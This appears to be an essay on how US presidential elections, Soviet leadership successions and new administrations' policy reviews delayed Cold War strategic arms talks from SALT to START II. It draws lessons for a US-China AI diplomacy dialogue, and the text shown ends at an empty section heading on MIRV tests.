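# Leadership turnover and election cycles as lost time in superpower arms control, and what they imply for AI diplomacy

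## Superpower arms talks and the leaders who had to approve them

From November 1969 to July 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated, with interruptions, over limits on their nuclear weapons. Diplomats, officers and weapons specialists met for weeks or months at a time in Helsinki, Vienna and Geneva, and their work led to five major agreements. Several of the interruptions came when power was changing hands or about to. American presidents faced elections, new administrations ordered long studies before they would negotiate, and three Soviet leaders died between 1982 and 1985. How much time was lost to these changes, rather than to disputes the two governments would have had under any leaders, matters for AI diplomacy now. In September 2026 the United States and China announced government talks on advanced AI, called the Super Intelligence Dialogue ("super intelligence" is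 the Trump administration's name for AI), and the American side faces the same schedule of elections.

### The talks from 1969 to 1991

Most of the bargaining concerned strategic weapons: land-based intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched missiles, and heavy bombers. Two technologies complicated efforts to limit them. MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles) allowed one missile to carry several warheads, each aimed at a separate target, so a limit on missiles no longer limited warheads. Ballistic missile defence used radars and interceptor missiles to destroy incoming warheads, so a working defence on one side gave the other a reason to build more missiles to get through it.

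| Talks | Opened | Treaty or agreement signed | Leaders at the opening | Leaders at the signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I (Strategic Arms Limitation Talks) | 17 November 1969 | 26 May 1972 | Nixon, Brezhnev | Nixon, Brezhnev |
| SALT II | November 1972 | 18 June 1979 | Nixon, Brezhnev | Carter, Brezhnev |
| INF talks (intermediate-range nuclear forces) | 30 November 1981 | 8 December 1987 | Reagan, Brezhnev | Reagan, Gorbachev |
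| START (Strategic Arms Reduction Talks) | 29 June 1982 | 31 July 1991 | Reagan, Brezhnev | Bush, Gorbachev |
| Nuclear and Space Talks (INF, START and space weapons together) | 12 March 1985 | the INF and START treaties above; nothing on space weapons | Reagan, Gorbachev | as above |

SALT I produced two agreements. The ABM (anti-ballistic missile) Treaty allowed each side 200 interceptors, later 100, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. The Interim Agreement froze missile launchers at about their existing numbers for five years, and *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) describes it as essentially a holding action. The two governments wanted SALT II to replace that freeze with a lasting treaty. At Vladivostok in November 1974, President Ford and General Secretary Brezhnev agreed on a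 framework that allowed each side 2,400 missiles and bombers, of which 1,320 could carry MIRVs. Carter and Brezhnev signed the finished treaty in June 1979, but after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan Carter asked the Senate to delay its debate, and the United States never ratified it, according to FAS.

The INF talks dealt with shorter-range land-based missiles, which could reach Western Europe from Soviet territory or the reverse. The Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads, in 1977. NATO responded in December 1979 with an offer to negotiate and a plan to station 572 American missiles in Europe from late 1983. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, preliminary discussions took place in Geneva in the autumn of 1980, a year before the talks formally opened. The Soviet delegation walked out on 23 November 1983, as the first American missiles arrived.

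START began in Geneva seven months after the INF talks had begun. The Reagan administration had recast SALT as START, and the two sides held rounds from June 1982 until late 1983, according to the US State Department Office of the Historian's *Preface* to the START documents of the Reagan years. Neither the INF talks nor START took place in 1984. In January 1985 the foreign ministers, George Shultz and Andrei Gromyko, agreed to restart both within the Nuclear and Space Talks, to which each country sent one delegation divided into three groups.

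Only SALT I ended under the two leaders who began it, and it took thirty months. The INF talks took six years, SALT II more than six and a half, and START nine. By itself, this pattern is weak evidence that turnover slowed the talks, since a negotiation that runs long for other reasons will also outlast more leaders.

### What a delegation could settle

The heads of delegation were senior people, but they worked from written instructions and had little power to agree to anything on their own. According to the Office of the Historian's *Preface* to the SALT I documents, presidential decisions on instructions for the American delegation fill seventeen memoranda. Some were detailed enough to cover replies, such as the National Security Council's *Further Instructions for the Strategic Arms Limitations Talks at Helsinki (SALT V)*, which set out what the delegation should do if the Soviet side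 raised a particular point. Under the *Instructions for SALT, Geneva, September 24, 1973* (1973), the delegation was to seek a Soviet reaction to proposals from the previous May, and Nixon would reconsider the American position only after receiving it. According to a statement in the Reagan Library (1982), Reagan gave final approval to the first START instructions on 25 June 1982, four days before the talks opened.

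Soviet negotiators' instructions came from a committee that insiders called the Big Five. Its formal name was the Politburo Commission for the Supervision of the Negotiations, after the Communist Party's ruling committee, the Politburo. Aleksandr Savel'yev and Nikolay Detinov, who both took part in its work, date it to 1969 in *The Big Five* (1995). A more junior body, the Little Five, coordinated the ministries and agencies, according to the research organisation CNA (2024). Yuri Nazarkin, who led the Soviet START delegation from April 1989, lists the main players as the party's Central Committee, the foreign and defence ministries, the commission for military industry and the KGB. He writes in *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* (2021) that agreeing instructions among them was no easier than negotiating with the Americans.

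The delegations did a great deal within their instructions. After the Vladivostok summit, the SALT II teams met almost continuously to turn points that ministers had agreed in principle into treaty language. At the end of SALT I, the two heads of delegation initialled agreed statements that fixed the meaning of particular clauses. In START, a working group of military and technical experts drew up the inspections, data exchanges and rules on missile-test signals before the ambassadors completed the verification system and reported it to their capitals. A delegation could also work out who needed to meet to settle a dispute. On 4 July 1991, at the American ambassador's reception in Geneva, Nazarkin and his American counterpart, Linton Brooks, reviewed the remaining disputes and concluded that only the two countries' military chiefs could resolve them. The chiefs met within days, and Bush and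 Gorbachev signed the treaty on 31 July.

Negotiators who went further than this were usually overruled or reprimanded. According to the reference work *American Foreign Relations*, the American Paul Nitze and the Soviet Yuli Kvitsinsky reached a tentative compromise in the INF talks during a "walk in the woods" outside Geneva, but their superiors did not approve it. Richard Burt, the chief American negotiator in START from 1989, made tentative deals with Nazarkin that the White House then rejected, according to a history by Michael Beschloss and Strobe Talbott that Nazarkin quotes. In late 1989 Burt and Nazarkin "thought aloud" about limits on sea-launched cruise missiles. The discussion leaked to the *New York Times*, and Moscow reprimanded Nazarkin for exceeding his instructions. The two governments later adopted roughly the solution he and Burt had discussed.

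The leaders made the main decisions, including which weapons counted, how high the ceilings would be, and whether limits on offensive missiles depended on limits on defence. SALT I had deadlocked over that last point by the end of 1970. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, and Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, broke the deadlock outside the delegations. Garrity and Mahan's *Nixon and Arms Control* reconstructs the exchange from Nixon's secret tapes. On 9 January 1971 Kissinger proposed coupling a treaty on missile defence with a freeze on offensive missiles, and left the details to the formal talks. The Politburo agreed in principle in February and accepted the basic terms in late April. Kissinger still wanted the word "simultaneously" in the Soviet premier's letter about the two agreements, but Dobrynin replied that going back to the Politburo would cause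 ill will and delay. Kissinger settled for putting the American understanding on record himself. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, learned of the deal the day before Nixon announced it on 20 May.

The same division of labour held in the 1980s. Before the Reykjavik summit of October 1986, senior Soviet officials, including the head of the Politburo commission, the KGB chief and the defence minister, signed a paper for the Central Committee. The Soviet position for the summit included draft directives for Gorbachev and Reagan to issue jointly to their foreign ministers, according to documents published by Drell and Shultz. When leaders did not change their positions, delegations could meet for years without result. In the space and defence group, Nazarkin recalls, the record of each meeting repeated the one before. In February 1986 he had suggested to the Soviet foreign minister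 that Moscow stop demanding a binding pledge to keep the ABM Treaty as a condition for START, but the Soviet government did not drop the demand until September 1989.

A change of leader can therefore stall a negotiation even while its delegations keep meeting. But it need not, because instructions stay in force until someone withdraws them, and committees like the Big Five did not dissolve when a General Secretary died.

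### Two ways of choosing a leader

An American president serves four years, and since 1951 the Constitution has barred anyone from winning more than two elections. The parties choose their candidates in state primaries and caucuses from about February to June and confirm them at summer conventions. The vote is in early November, and the winner takes office about eleven weeks later, on 20 January. Until then the outgoing president keeps full legal authority, but a foreign government has good reason to wait for the next one. Campaigns also affect diplomacy well before the primaries. In the spring of 1971, a year and a half before the vote, Nixon was already preparing for a hard re-election fight, and Garrity and Mahan found him intent on getting personal credit for SALT.

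After inauguration, a new president has to nominate secretaries of state and defence and the ambassadors who head the negotiating delegations, and the Senate has to confirm them. George H. W. Bush nominated Burt on 2 February 1989, thirteen days into his term, and approved the American positions on START on 19 June, two days before the talks resumed, according to the Office of the Historian's *Preface* to the START documents of 1989–1991.

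Once a treaty is signed, the Senate is involved again, because ratification needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. Nixon did not need the Senate's consent for half of SALT I, the Interim Agreement, according to NTI's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Treaty (SALT I)*, although both houses of Congress passed a resolution on it. SALT II did need the Senate's consent, and Carter signed it less than seventeen months before the 1980 election.

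A Soviet General Secretary had no fixed term or election day, and stayed until he died or his colleagues removed him, as they had removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964. The Politburo, with a dozen or so full members, chose a successor in private, and the much larger Central Committee then formally elected him. Brezhnev, Yuri Andropov and Konstantin Chernenko each had a successor within four days of his death. Gorbachev, the Politburo's youngest member, took over on 11 March 1985, within hours of Chernenko's death according to The Foreign Service Journal (2012), and the Geneva talks resumed the next day. Chernenko's government had agreed to those talks in January, so Gorbachev inherited the date and almost certainly a set of instructions for them.

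The Soviet system lacked a way to replace a leader too ill to govern, and this could slow decisions more than the succession itself. The Soviet Union also had its own political calendar, built around the party congress, which met every five years and elected the Central Committee. The congress of 30 March to 9 April 1971 fell in the middle of Kissinger's exchange with Dobrynin. Dobrynin spent much of February to April in Moscow and told Kissinger that the congress was occupying the leadership.

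Between January 1969 and July 1991, the leadership changed five times in Washington and three times in Moscow. Four of the American changes took place on 20 January. The other came on 9 August 1974, when Nixon resigned and Ford replaced him.

### Four dates for each interruption

To compare an American inauguration with a Soviet funeral, and to add up the time lost to each, one needs the same four dates for every case:

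- **Last formal session:** the day the full delegations last met before the interruption.
- **Change of leader:** the day the new leader took office, which for a General Secretary means the day of his election.
- **Next formal session:** the day the delegations met again.
- **Return to the earlier terms:** the day both sides again accepted, as the basis for their talks, what they had accepted before the change.

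The *gap in talks* is the number of months from the change of leader to the next formal session, or from the suspension if the talks broke off for some other reason, as with the walkout of 1983. In 1989 the gap lasted five months, from 20 January to 21 June. The *time to recover* is the number of months from the change of leader until the two sides are back at their earlier terms, and it can be much longer than the gap. Carter's administration had proposals ready in March 1977, two months after the inauguration. But Carter had set out to wipe "the slate clean" of what Kissinger had negotiated, as the Office of the Historian's *Preface* to the SALT II documents quotes him, and the Soviet government rejected the new offer. The two measures usually overlap, so adding them would count some months twice.

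The date of the last formal session helps check whether a change of leader caused the gap in talks, though it is not part of either measure. If the delegations had stopped meeting long before the new leader arrived, the change cannot explain the whole gap.

The return to earlier terms is harder to date than the other three. In 1969 there were no earlier terms. After Reykjavik each side relied on its own notes of the parameters the working group had discussed. Nazarkin says the parameters were never officially agreed, though they became the skeleton of the START treaty. Any date for a return to terms like those involves some judgement.

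Delegations also went home regularly when nothing was wrong. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Overview of the INF Negotiations* (1988) gives the dates of all eight INF rounds between March 1985 and December 1987, when neither country changed its leader and the talks ended in a treaty. The seven recesses between those rounds lasted 28 to 84 days and averaged about 60. The recess after the opening round of SALT I lasted nearly four months, from 22 December 1969 to April 1970. A two-month gap after a change of leader may therefore be just a break the delegations would have taken anyway, and part of a five-month gap may be too.

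## Election years: talks that stopped before the vote

Some of the delay caused by a change of president comes before the change happens. Around the American elections of 1964, 1968 and 1976, leaders in Washington or Moscow put off business that both sides said they wanted to finish, sometimes while their delegations kept meeting.

### Why an incumbent holds back and the other side waits

An arms agreement requires a president to give up something specific, such as a new missile. In exchange, the Soviet force ends up smaller than it would otherwise have become, which voters cannot easily see. A primary challenger can attack the concession without saying what he would have obtained instead, and his audience is the president's own party. The president cannot answer by pointing to a treaty in force, because the Senate is unlikely to vote on one during a campaign. A president who signs before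 the election therefore faces most of the criticism before he gets most of the credit. Opponents inside the government also have more influence in an election year, because the president worries more that a general might criticise the treaty in public.

According to the Office of the Historian, Johnson's administration did not press the Senate in the summer of 1964 to approve a convention on consulates with the Soviet Union, because it feared a fight with Republican hardliners, and East-West negotiations in general paused for the campaign. The Senate approved the convention only in March 1967. The campaign explains only the first few months of that delay, because the Vietnam War then froze relations.

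The foreign government has two reasons to wait. The next president may offer better terms, or may disown whatever his predecessor signed. Both reasons depend on what it believes about the candidates, and a candidate can change those beliefs with a speech or a private message. If it expects the challenger to be tougher and to honour existing agreements, it has reason to hurry instead.

Quandt (1986), in *The electoral cycle and the conduct of foreign policy*, fitted such behaviour into a four-year cycle. Quandt, a political scientist, had worked on the Middle East on the National Security Council staff under Nixon and Carter. In his account, a new president starts with energy, little experience and positions left over from the campaign. By the second year he is more realistic, but congressional elections are coming. In the third he wants results he can show to voters and drops efforts that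 seem unlikely to produce them. In the fourth the campaign takes up his time and makes him less willing to take risks. A re-elected president does best early in his second term, before his influence declines. The cycle is a tendency with large exceptions, such as Nixon's signing of SALT I less than six months before the 1972 election.

In *Ballots, Bullets, and Bargains* (2015), the former senior American diplomat Michael Armacost follows the electoral calendar stage by stage. In *Presidential Elections and Foreign Policy*, Jervis (2016) recommends the book as an excellent discussion. Armacost argues that a fight for the nomination can force an incumbent to make wholesale policy changes to hold off a rival in his own party. A re-election campaign can also push a president to deal with a problem he has neglected, so elections do not always delay diplomacy. The weeks between the vote and the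 inauguration are awkward because the successor already has the mandate.

### 1968: an invasion, then an election

Johnson withdrew from the 1968 presidential race in March, so he had no campaign reason to avoid Moscow, and he strongly wanted to open strategic arms talks before he left office. He had been asking for them since early 1967, but the Soviet leaders had put him off by linking them to Vietnam and the Middle East. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, agreed in June 1968, and the two governments announced the planned talks on 1 July.

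According to the Office of the Historian, on 19 August the Soviet leaders invited Johnson to Leningrad for early October. The next day Kosygin proposed that delegations begin work in Geneva on 30 September, and the White House prepared to announce the summit on 21 August. But Warsaw Pact forces invaded Czechoslovakia on 20 August, and the White House postponed the announcement. Clark Clifford, the defence secretary, had warned in late July that the Soviet Union might intervene and advised Johnson not to rush.

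Johnson did not give up, and in September he had his advisers sound out Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, about a meeting. Moscow responded favourably, but now the Americans hesitated. Charles Bohlen, the State Department's senior Soviet specialist, argued that the world would read a summit as condoning the invasion and that it would hurt efforts to strengthen NATO. Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, wanted the Kremlin to first set a date for withdrawing its troops. The two governments were still exchanging views on an agenda when Nixon won the election on 5 November.

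In mid-November, after talking to Dobrynin, Rostow reported that Moscow was "clearly ready to go". He thought the Soviet leaders, like Johnson, wanted to carry the momentum into the next administration. Clifford and Secretary of State Dean Rusk advised Johnson to go ahead. "It could be a year before a Nixon team is ready to do this," Clifford said. The administration told Nixon of its plan and proposed a meeting in Geneva on 16 and 17 December to the Soviet foreign minister, Gromyko, but received no firm answer. By 11 December the White House had cooled on the idea, and Nixon had already let Moscow know that he "seriously objected" to it. A week later Kissinger, whom Nixon had chosen as national security adviser, told a Soviet embassy official that a summit before the inauguration could only be propaganda to embarrass the new administration. He added that Nixon was very interested in serious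 talks on missiles and wanted lasting settlements.

Formal talks opened on 17 November 1969, thirteen and a half months after the date Kosygin had proposed. The delay divides into three periods:

- From 30 September to 16 December 1968, eleven weeks, the invasion was the main cause. The Soviet side was willing, and the Americans who objected did so because of Czechoslovakia.
- From 16 December to 20 January, five weeks, the election was the main cause.
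- The ten months after the inauguration belong to Nixon's review of policy and to whatever else held him back that year.

The election delayed the talks by at most those five weeks before the inauguration, since Moscow never accepted the December date. It is harder to put an upper limit on the delay caused by the invasion of Czechoslovakia. Without the invasion, the delegations would have met five weeks before the vote, and Nixon would have inherited talks already under way. Those would have been more awkward to leave idle than talks that had not begun, so the invasion may also explain some of the ten months in 1969. Clifford's guess of a year, made in late November 1968, was wrong by only a week or so.

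### 1976: the deal Ford did not close

By the start of 1976, two disputes were keeping the Vladivostok terms from becoming a SALT II treaty. One was over cruise missiles, small pilotless jets that fly too low for radar to track easily. The United States was years ahead in developing them and could launch them from aircraft, ships, submarines or land. The other was over the Backfire, a medium-range Soviet bomber that could perhaps reach the United States on a one-way flight. Washington wanted to count it as a strategic weapon. Brezhnev took the demand personally and, in Kissinger's word, "exploded" over it when he met Ford in Helsinki in July 1975.

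Ronald Reagan entered the race for the Republican nomination on 20 November 1975 and attacked détente, the policy of easing tensions with Moscow. Three weeks later Kissinger, now secretary of state, told Ford by telephone that a SALT agreement was "within our grasp" and that they could "smash our opponents". In *Kissinger to Ford*, Burr (2014) interprets the call as an attempt to get Ford's help against the Pentagon, where Donald Rumsfeld had just become defence secretary.

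Kissinger arrived in Moscow in January with a proposal to count new Backfires against the overall ceiling of 2,400. The Pentagon preferred this option, but he thought it was hopeless. Brezhnev refused, and gave the bomber's radius as 2,200 kilometres, less than half the CIA's estimate. Kissinger then proposed putting the disputed weapons in a separate category for five years, with limits of 275 Backfires for the Soviet Union and 25 surface ships carrying cruise missiles for the United States. Brezhnev made a counteroffer. He accepted the American proposal to count each bomber with long-range cruise missiles against the limit of 1,320 MIRVed weapons, but wanted the planned American B-1 bomber to count as three. He also offered a written assurance that the Backfire would not gain the ability to reach the United States. In return, he wanted to limit all ship-based and land-based cruise missiles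 to a range of 600 kilometres.

In *Talking Points for Today's NSC Meeting on SALT* (1976), national security adviser Brent Scowcroft told Ford on 21 January that the Soviet side seemed "quite interested in reaching an agreement". The meeting went badly. The Pentagon itself had proposed counting ships with cruise missiles, but Admiral James Holloway, the acting chairman of the Joint Chiefs, now said the Navy had no programme to put them on surface ships. Kissinger was therefore offering to trade a weapon that the Navy did not plan to build. William Clements, the deputy defence secretary, called it a very poor trade. "I am dumbfounded by what you are saying today," Ford told Holloway, according to *SALT II*, a history by the Pentagon's OSD Historical Office.

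On 16 February, eight days before the New Hampshire primary, Ford sent Moscow a different offer. His *Note From President Ford to the Soviet Leadership* proposed signing a treaty on everything already settled and deferring the two disputes. Under an interim agreement until 1 January 1979, neither side would deploy cruise missiles with a range above 600 kilometres at sea or on land, and the Soviet Union would not speed up Backfire production. Gromyko had told Kissinger in January that deferral was out of the question. But a few days earlier Dobrynin had thought Moscow might accept deferral if the deferral left out the Backfire, according to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Meeting of the National Security Council*. Fred Iklé, the director of the arms control agency, thought the chances of Soviet acceptance were quite good.

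Ford disagreed. The White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1976) records him telling Iklé that morning, "I don't think it has much chance." He said it was not his preferred way to go, but it was manageable "as long as we have everyone on board". Rumsfeld was on board, and deferral was popular in the Pentagon because it might allow cruise missiles without limits. Ford had chosen an offer that his own government could unite behind over one that Brezhnev was likely to accept.

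In his reply of 17 March, *Letter From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Ford* (1976), Brezhnev complained that the new offer went backwards, because in January the Americans had accepted a ban on submarine-launched cruise missiles with a range above 600 kilometres. He thought it unrealistic to expect the missiles to be easier to ban once factories were producing them. But he also wrote that few issues remained and that the two governments could finish "within a very short period of time". According to the White House record of a meeting the next day, Ford told his advisers that the letter raised the possibility of having to suspend the talks for 1976. Rumsfeld listed deferring the matter until the following year as one of the options.

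Ford never announced a suspension of the SALT talks, and the word overstates what happened. When the National Security Council discussed the talks on 30 July, Kissinger said the two governments had in effect not communicated on the main issues since March. The delegation in Geneva had, however, reached substantial agreement on how to define and limit heavy missiles. Ford said he wanted to proceed "regardless of any political problems". Kissinger suggested lowering the ceiling to 2,150 and dropping the demand for a strict numerical limit on the Backfire, while General George Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wanted to keep the February offer. Scowcroft pointed out that Moscow had shown no interest in that offer. The meeting ended without a decision between the two positions. Kissinger also said the Senate was unlikely to ratify anything before March 1977, which left little reason to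 hurry.

### Had the Pentagon already blocked a deal?

There is a good case that the Pentagon had already stopped the negotiation and the election only ended it. The quarrel over the Backfire and cruise missiles was more than a year old when the primaries began, and Brezhnev had turned down an earlier compromise in October 1975, before Reagan declared his candidacy. Defence officials resisted every formula that limited cruise missiles but not the Backfire. The historian David Tal blames Rumsfeld, his predecessor James Schlesinger and the Joint Chiefs for insisting on including some weapons and excluding others in ways that contradicted what had been agreed at Vladivostok.

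Pentagon opposition was not new in 1976, though, and presidents had not always given way to it. The OSD Historical Office describes a similar revolt in May 1973, when Clements and the Joint Chiefs objected to the instructions for the SALT II delegation. Nixon, who had no election ahead of him, asked what Kissinger wanted him to do, and Kissinger drafted a memorandum for Nixon's signature ordering the Chiefs to comply. This did not produce a treaty either, because the Soviet Union would not accept limits that froze the American lead in MIRVs. The episode shows only that a president could override the Pentagon when he chose to.

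The histories that address Ford's choice mostly connect it with the campaign. The Office of the Historian says he slowed the momentum toward an arms agreement in response to Reagan's challenge. Burr adds that Ford feared an attack from the Republican right, especially if the Joint Chiefs criticised a treaty, and cites the diplomat and historian Raymond Garthoff, who held that the administration shelved détente until after the election. A Defense Department history describes Rumsfeld using public disenchantment with détente to argue successfully against substantive new talks. On these accounts, the primaries made the Pentagon's long-standing objections politically riskier to overrule.

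That seems the better reading, with some reservations. Ford did not mention Reagan in the recorded discussions of 16 February, 18 March and 30 July, so the link rests on the timing and on historians' judgement. Reagan had also not yet won a primary when Ford first spoke of suspending the talks; his first victory came in North Carolina on 23 March. But the terms on offer were not hopeless. The treaty Carter signed in 1979 dealt with both disputes by means already on the table in early 1976: a temporary ban on deploying long-range cruise missiles at sea and on land, and a written Soviet assurance about the Backfire.

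Ten months passed between Brezhnev's letter and Carter's inauguration on 20 January 1977. A gap counted from the inauguration leaves them out, so they need to be counted separately. About two and a half of those months came after Ford lost the election, and turnover explains them fairly well. It explains only some of the seven and a half months before the vote, because the two sides had already failed for sixteen months to turn the Vladivostok terms into a treaty, and Ford might not have reached one even without a campaign.

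### 1992–93: a departure as a deadline

In June 1992 George H. W. Bush and Russian President Boris Yeltsin agreed in Washington on the outline of START II. Each country would cut its strategic warheads to between 3,000 and 3,500, and neither would keep MIRVs on land-based missiles. Bush lost the election on 3 November. Several disputes remained, chiefly about money. Russia wanted to reuse silos built for its largest missile, the SS-18, and to keep some of its six-warhead SS-19s by removing five warheads from each. The Americans accepted 90 converted silos and 105 modified missiles. The foreign ministers settled most of the remaining points in Geneva at the end of December, and Bush and Yeltsin signed the treaty in Moscow on 3 January 1993, seventeen days before Bill Clinton took office.

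Like Johnson in December 1968, Bush no longer had an electoral reason for caution and had a few weeks in which to finish. But he and Yeltsin had settled the main terms before the vote, while Johnson was still trying to arrange the first meeting. Clinton, unlike Nixon, did not try to stop the outgoing president. Bush had agreed to the outline in June despite a primary challenge that spring from the commentator Pat Buchanan. The treaty was much harder to attack from the right than SALT II had been, because it eliminated the Soviet-built heavy missiles that conservatives most feared.

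A deadline of this kind does not always work. Reagan left office with START unfinished. The deadline also did not help START II after it was signed. The Senate approved the treaty in January 1996 and the Russian parliament approved it, with conditions, in April 2000, but it never entered into force.

### A model of bargaining before an election

*Reelection and Renegotiation* (Peter Buisseret and Dan Bernhardt, 2018) models two governments negotiating while one of them faces an election. Whatever they agree before the vote becomes the starting point for renegotiation afterwards, and neither can commit in advance to how it will bargain later. The threat of replacement can therefore make agreement more likely or make the talks fail, and it also changes how the two sides divide the gains. The effect depends on the conflict between the governments and on how far each government's interests differ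 from those of the voters.

A much cruder example with invented numbers shows part of the logic. Suppose a foreign government values the incumbent's terms at 10 and gives the challenger an even chance of winning. If it expects terms worth 14 from the challenger, waiting is worth 12 on average, and it waits. If it expects terms worth only 4, waiting is worth 7, so it should sign now. It would give up as much as 3 to finish before the vote, which makes the election a deadline that helps the incumbent. This assumes the challenger would keep a signed agreement. If the challenger would instead tear it up and offer terms worth 4, signing early is also worth 7, and the government has no reason to hurry.

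START II fits the case in which agreements survive. Russia had little to gain from delay, because Yeltsin had little reason to expect much better terms from Clinton and could expect him to keep what Bush had signed. In December 1968, the Soviet leaders could not assume that the next president would keep to what his predecessor had done. Johnson had only a meeting to hold, with no treaty to sign, and Nixon had told the Soviet leaders in a message that holding it would count against them. They did not reply, as the example would lead us to expect.

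For 1976, the example fits Brezhnev's behavior better than Ford's. Because Reagan might become president, Moscow had reason to settle early, and Brezhnev made concessions in January and was still pressing for a quick conclusion in March. Ford would not accept the drawbacks of a deal, including his own party's reaction during the primaries, which the numbers above don't include.

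## Policy reviews in 1969 and 1989

A policy review is a formal study that a new administration orders before it decides what to seek in a negotiation. Nixon ordered one on strategic arms in 1969, and George H. W. Bush ordered another in 1989. Each time, nearly five months passed after the inauguration before Washington offered to talk or began talking. Bush's delay is harder to explain, because he had been Reagan's vice president for eight years and inherited a draft treaty, while Nixon had replaced a president of the other party.

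### From study directive to first session

A review begins when the president, or his national security adviser on his behalf, sends the departments a study directive with a question and a deadline. Officials then write options papers, which set out several possible positions and the arguments for and against each. After a committee of senior officials checks the papers, the president discusses them in the National Security Council with the secretaries of state and defence and his other main advisers. He then decides, and his staff turn the decision into instructions for the negotiator. The government controls the pace up to this point, but both sides must agree on a date for the first negotiating session.

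The days in brackets count from the inauguration on 20 January.

| Stage | 1969 | 1989 |
|---|---|---|
| Study directive | 6 March (day 45) | March |
| Options papers | 16 May (day 116) | ready by early June |
| National Security Council discussion | from 18 June (day 149) | 25 May to 15 June (days 125 to 146) |
| President's decision | 12 November (day 296) | 19 June (day 150) |
| First session | 17 November (day 301) | 19 June (day 150) |

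The procedure was new in 1969. Johnson had made his main foreign policy decisions at Tuesday lunches with no formal agenda, and the departments were often unsure afterwards exactly what he had decided, according to the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1969–1976, Volume II*. Kissinger proposed replacing the lunches with written studies and orderly meetings, and he used them heavily. The study on arms talks was number 28 in a series he had begun in January.

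### 1969: an offer before a position

In *National Security Study Memorandum 28*, Kissinger (1969) gave a steering committee ten weeks, until 15 May, to prepare options for "possible" talks with the Soviet Union. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency chaired the committee. For each option, the members had to evaluate the resulting balance of forces, predict the Soviet reaction, and suggest tactics. The NSSM-28 Working Group (1969) dated its report 16 May, one day late, with one annex unfinished, so the officials writing the study did not cause the administration's delay that spring.

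On 11 June William Rogers, the secretary of state, told Dobrynin that the United States would be ready to begin on 30 or 31 July, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. Nixon had not yet chosen a position. The council held its first full discussion a week later. Kissinger had advised Nixon to leave the options for the talks until the Review Group, a committee of senior officials that Kissinger chaired, had considered them, according to the notes to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting*. The Review Group met the day after the council. The Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Review Group Meeting* record that Kissinger told its members the steering committee now had to write specific negotiating packages for another council meeting on 25 June. A second study then brought the number of options to five.

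The Review Group met on 17 July, thirteen days before the date Rogers had offered. Gerard Smith, who was to lead the delegation, thought by then that everyone's position was "as clear as day" and saw no need for more papers, but he still needed guidance from Nixon before he could draft an opening statement. Nixon was about to leave on a foreign trip, and Kissinger did not expect the council to meet until Nixon returned, according to the Office of the Historian's July *Minutes of a Review Group Meeting*.

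If Moscow had accepted that date, Nixon would have had to decide in a hurry or send Smith with no proposal. Defence officials leaned towards an exploratory first phase, in which the delegation would probe Soviet intentions before committing itself. Smith worried about how Congress would react if he had only a list of possibilities to show after six months of study. Nixon issued his decision on preliminary talks on 12 November, according to the Nixon Library. That was 23 days after Moscow named a date and five days before the delegations met in Helsinki. The fixed date seems to have pushed the administration to finish its review, which suggests an earlier date might have ended it sooner.

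### Washington's six months and Moscow's four

Before Helsinki, the Americans prepared for the talks but also spent over four months waiting for a Soviet reply. The Office of the Historian describes the whole time as a "nine-month period of preparation". The delay divides most simply at 30 July, the first date that Washington offered. Washington accounts for the 191 days before it, which include seven weeks' notice for the Soviet side, and Moscow for the other 110.

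Washington's share of the delay had two overlapping causes: the policy review and linkage, Nixon's policy of making progress on one subject depend on progress on others. On 2 January 1969 Kissinger told Boris Sedov, an intelligence officer whose official post was counsellor at the Soviet embassy, that Nixon wanted to see more progress in Vietnam and the Middle East before committing himself to arms talks, according to the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Union, January 1969–October 1970*. Twelve days later Helmut Sonnenfeldt, a Soviet specialist on Kissinger's team, wrote that the new administration had to make its own assessment and consult its allies, and that both would "dictate some delay". On the day Nixon took office, the Soviet Foreign Ministry declared itself willing to discuss arms limits (Russian Life, 2007), so Moscow was not yet contributing to the delay.

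Linkage turned out to be looser than Kissinger had made it sound. When Rogers offered a date in June, the war in Vietnam was no nearer a settlement. Kissinger met Dobrynin the same day. In *Memorandum of Conversation with Ambassador Dobrynin*, Kissinger (1969) reported that the ambassador complimented the administration on moving one step at a time, with the Middle East first, then some discussion of Vietnam, and arms talks "only when the main outlines were set". On that account, arms talks could start once the other talks had begun, even if those had not succeeded.

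The progress of the study explains the timing of the June offer about as well as linkage does, because Rogers made the offer 26 days after the working group finished its report. The White House seems to have been holding back the State Department. In early May Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, told Dobrynin on instructions that Washington hoped to discuss a date and place soon. According to the Office of the Historian, Kissinger told Nixon that Thompson had done so before the president had decided how to proceed. Linkage probably added a few weeks to the time the study needed. Some of that delay may fall in the 45 days before the study was ordered on 6 March, though a new staff would have used part of that time to settle in anyway.

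Moscow's delay is harder to explain. Dobrynin promised Rogers a reply soon after he reached Moscow, and in July Smith heard that the Soviet government would probably propose opening talks in Vienna on 15 August. Nothing came until 17 October, when Dobrynin telephoned Kissinger to ask for a meeting. On 20 October he handed Nixon a proposal to open in Helsinki on 17 November. He did not explain the wait, according to the White House record, but he read out complaints from the Soviet leaders, who accused Washington of evading concrete discussion of major questions, threatening escalation in Vietnam and perhaps exploiting the Soviet quarrel with China.

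Moscow may have left the offer unanswered over the summer because it worried about looking eager, but that is a guess. Over dinner at Thompson's house in May, Dobrynin had said he had been under instructions for more than a month not to raise the arms talks. American newspapers were speculating that economic pressure made Moscow eager for them, and this had disturbed the Soviet leaders, according to the record that reached the White House. Nixon told Dobrynin that "real progress" in relations would be difficult until the Vietnam War ended, but he accepted the proposal of 20 October and went ahead with the talks.

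### The MIRV tests

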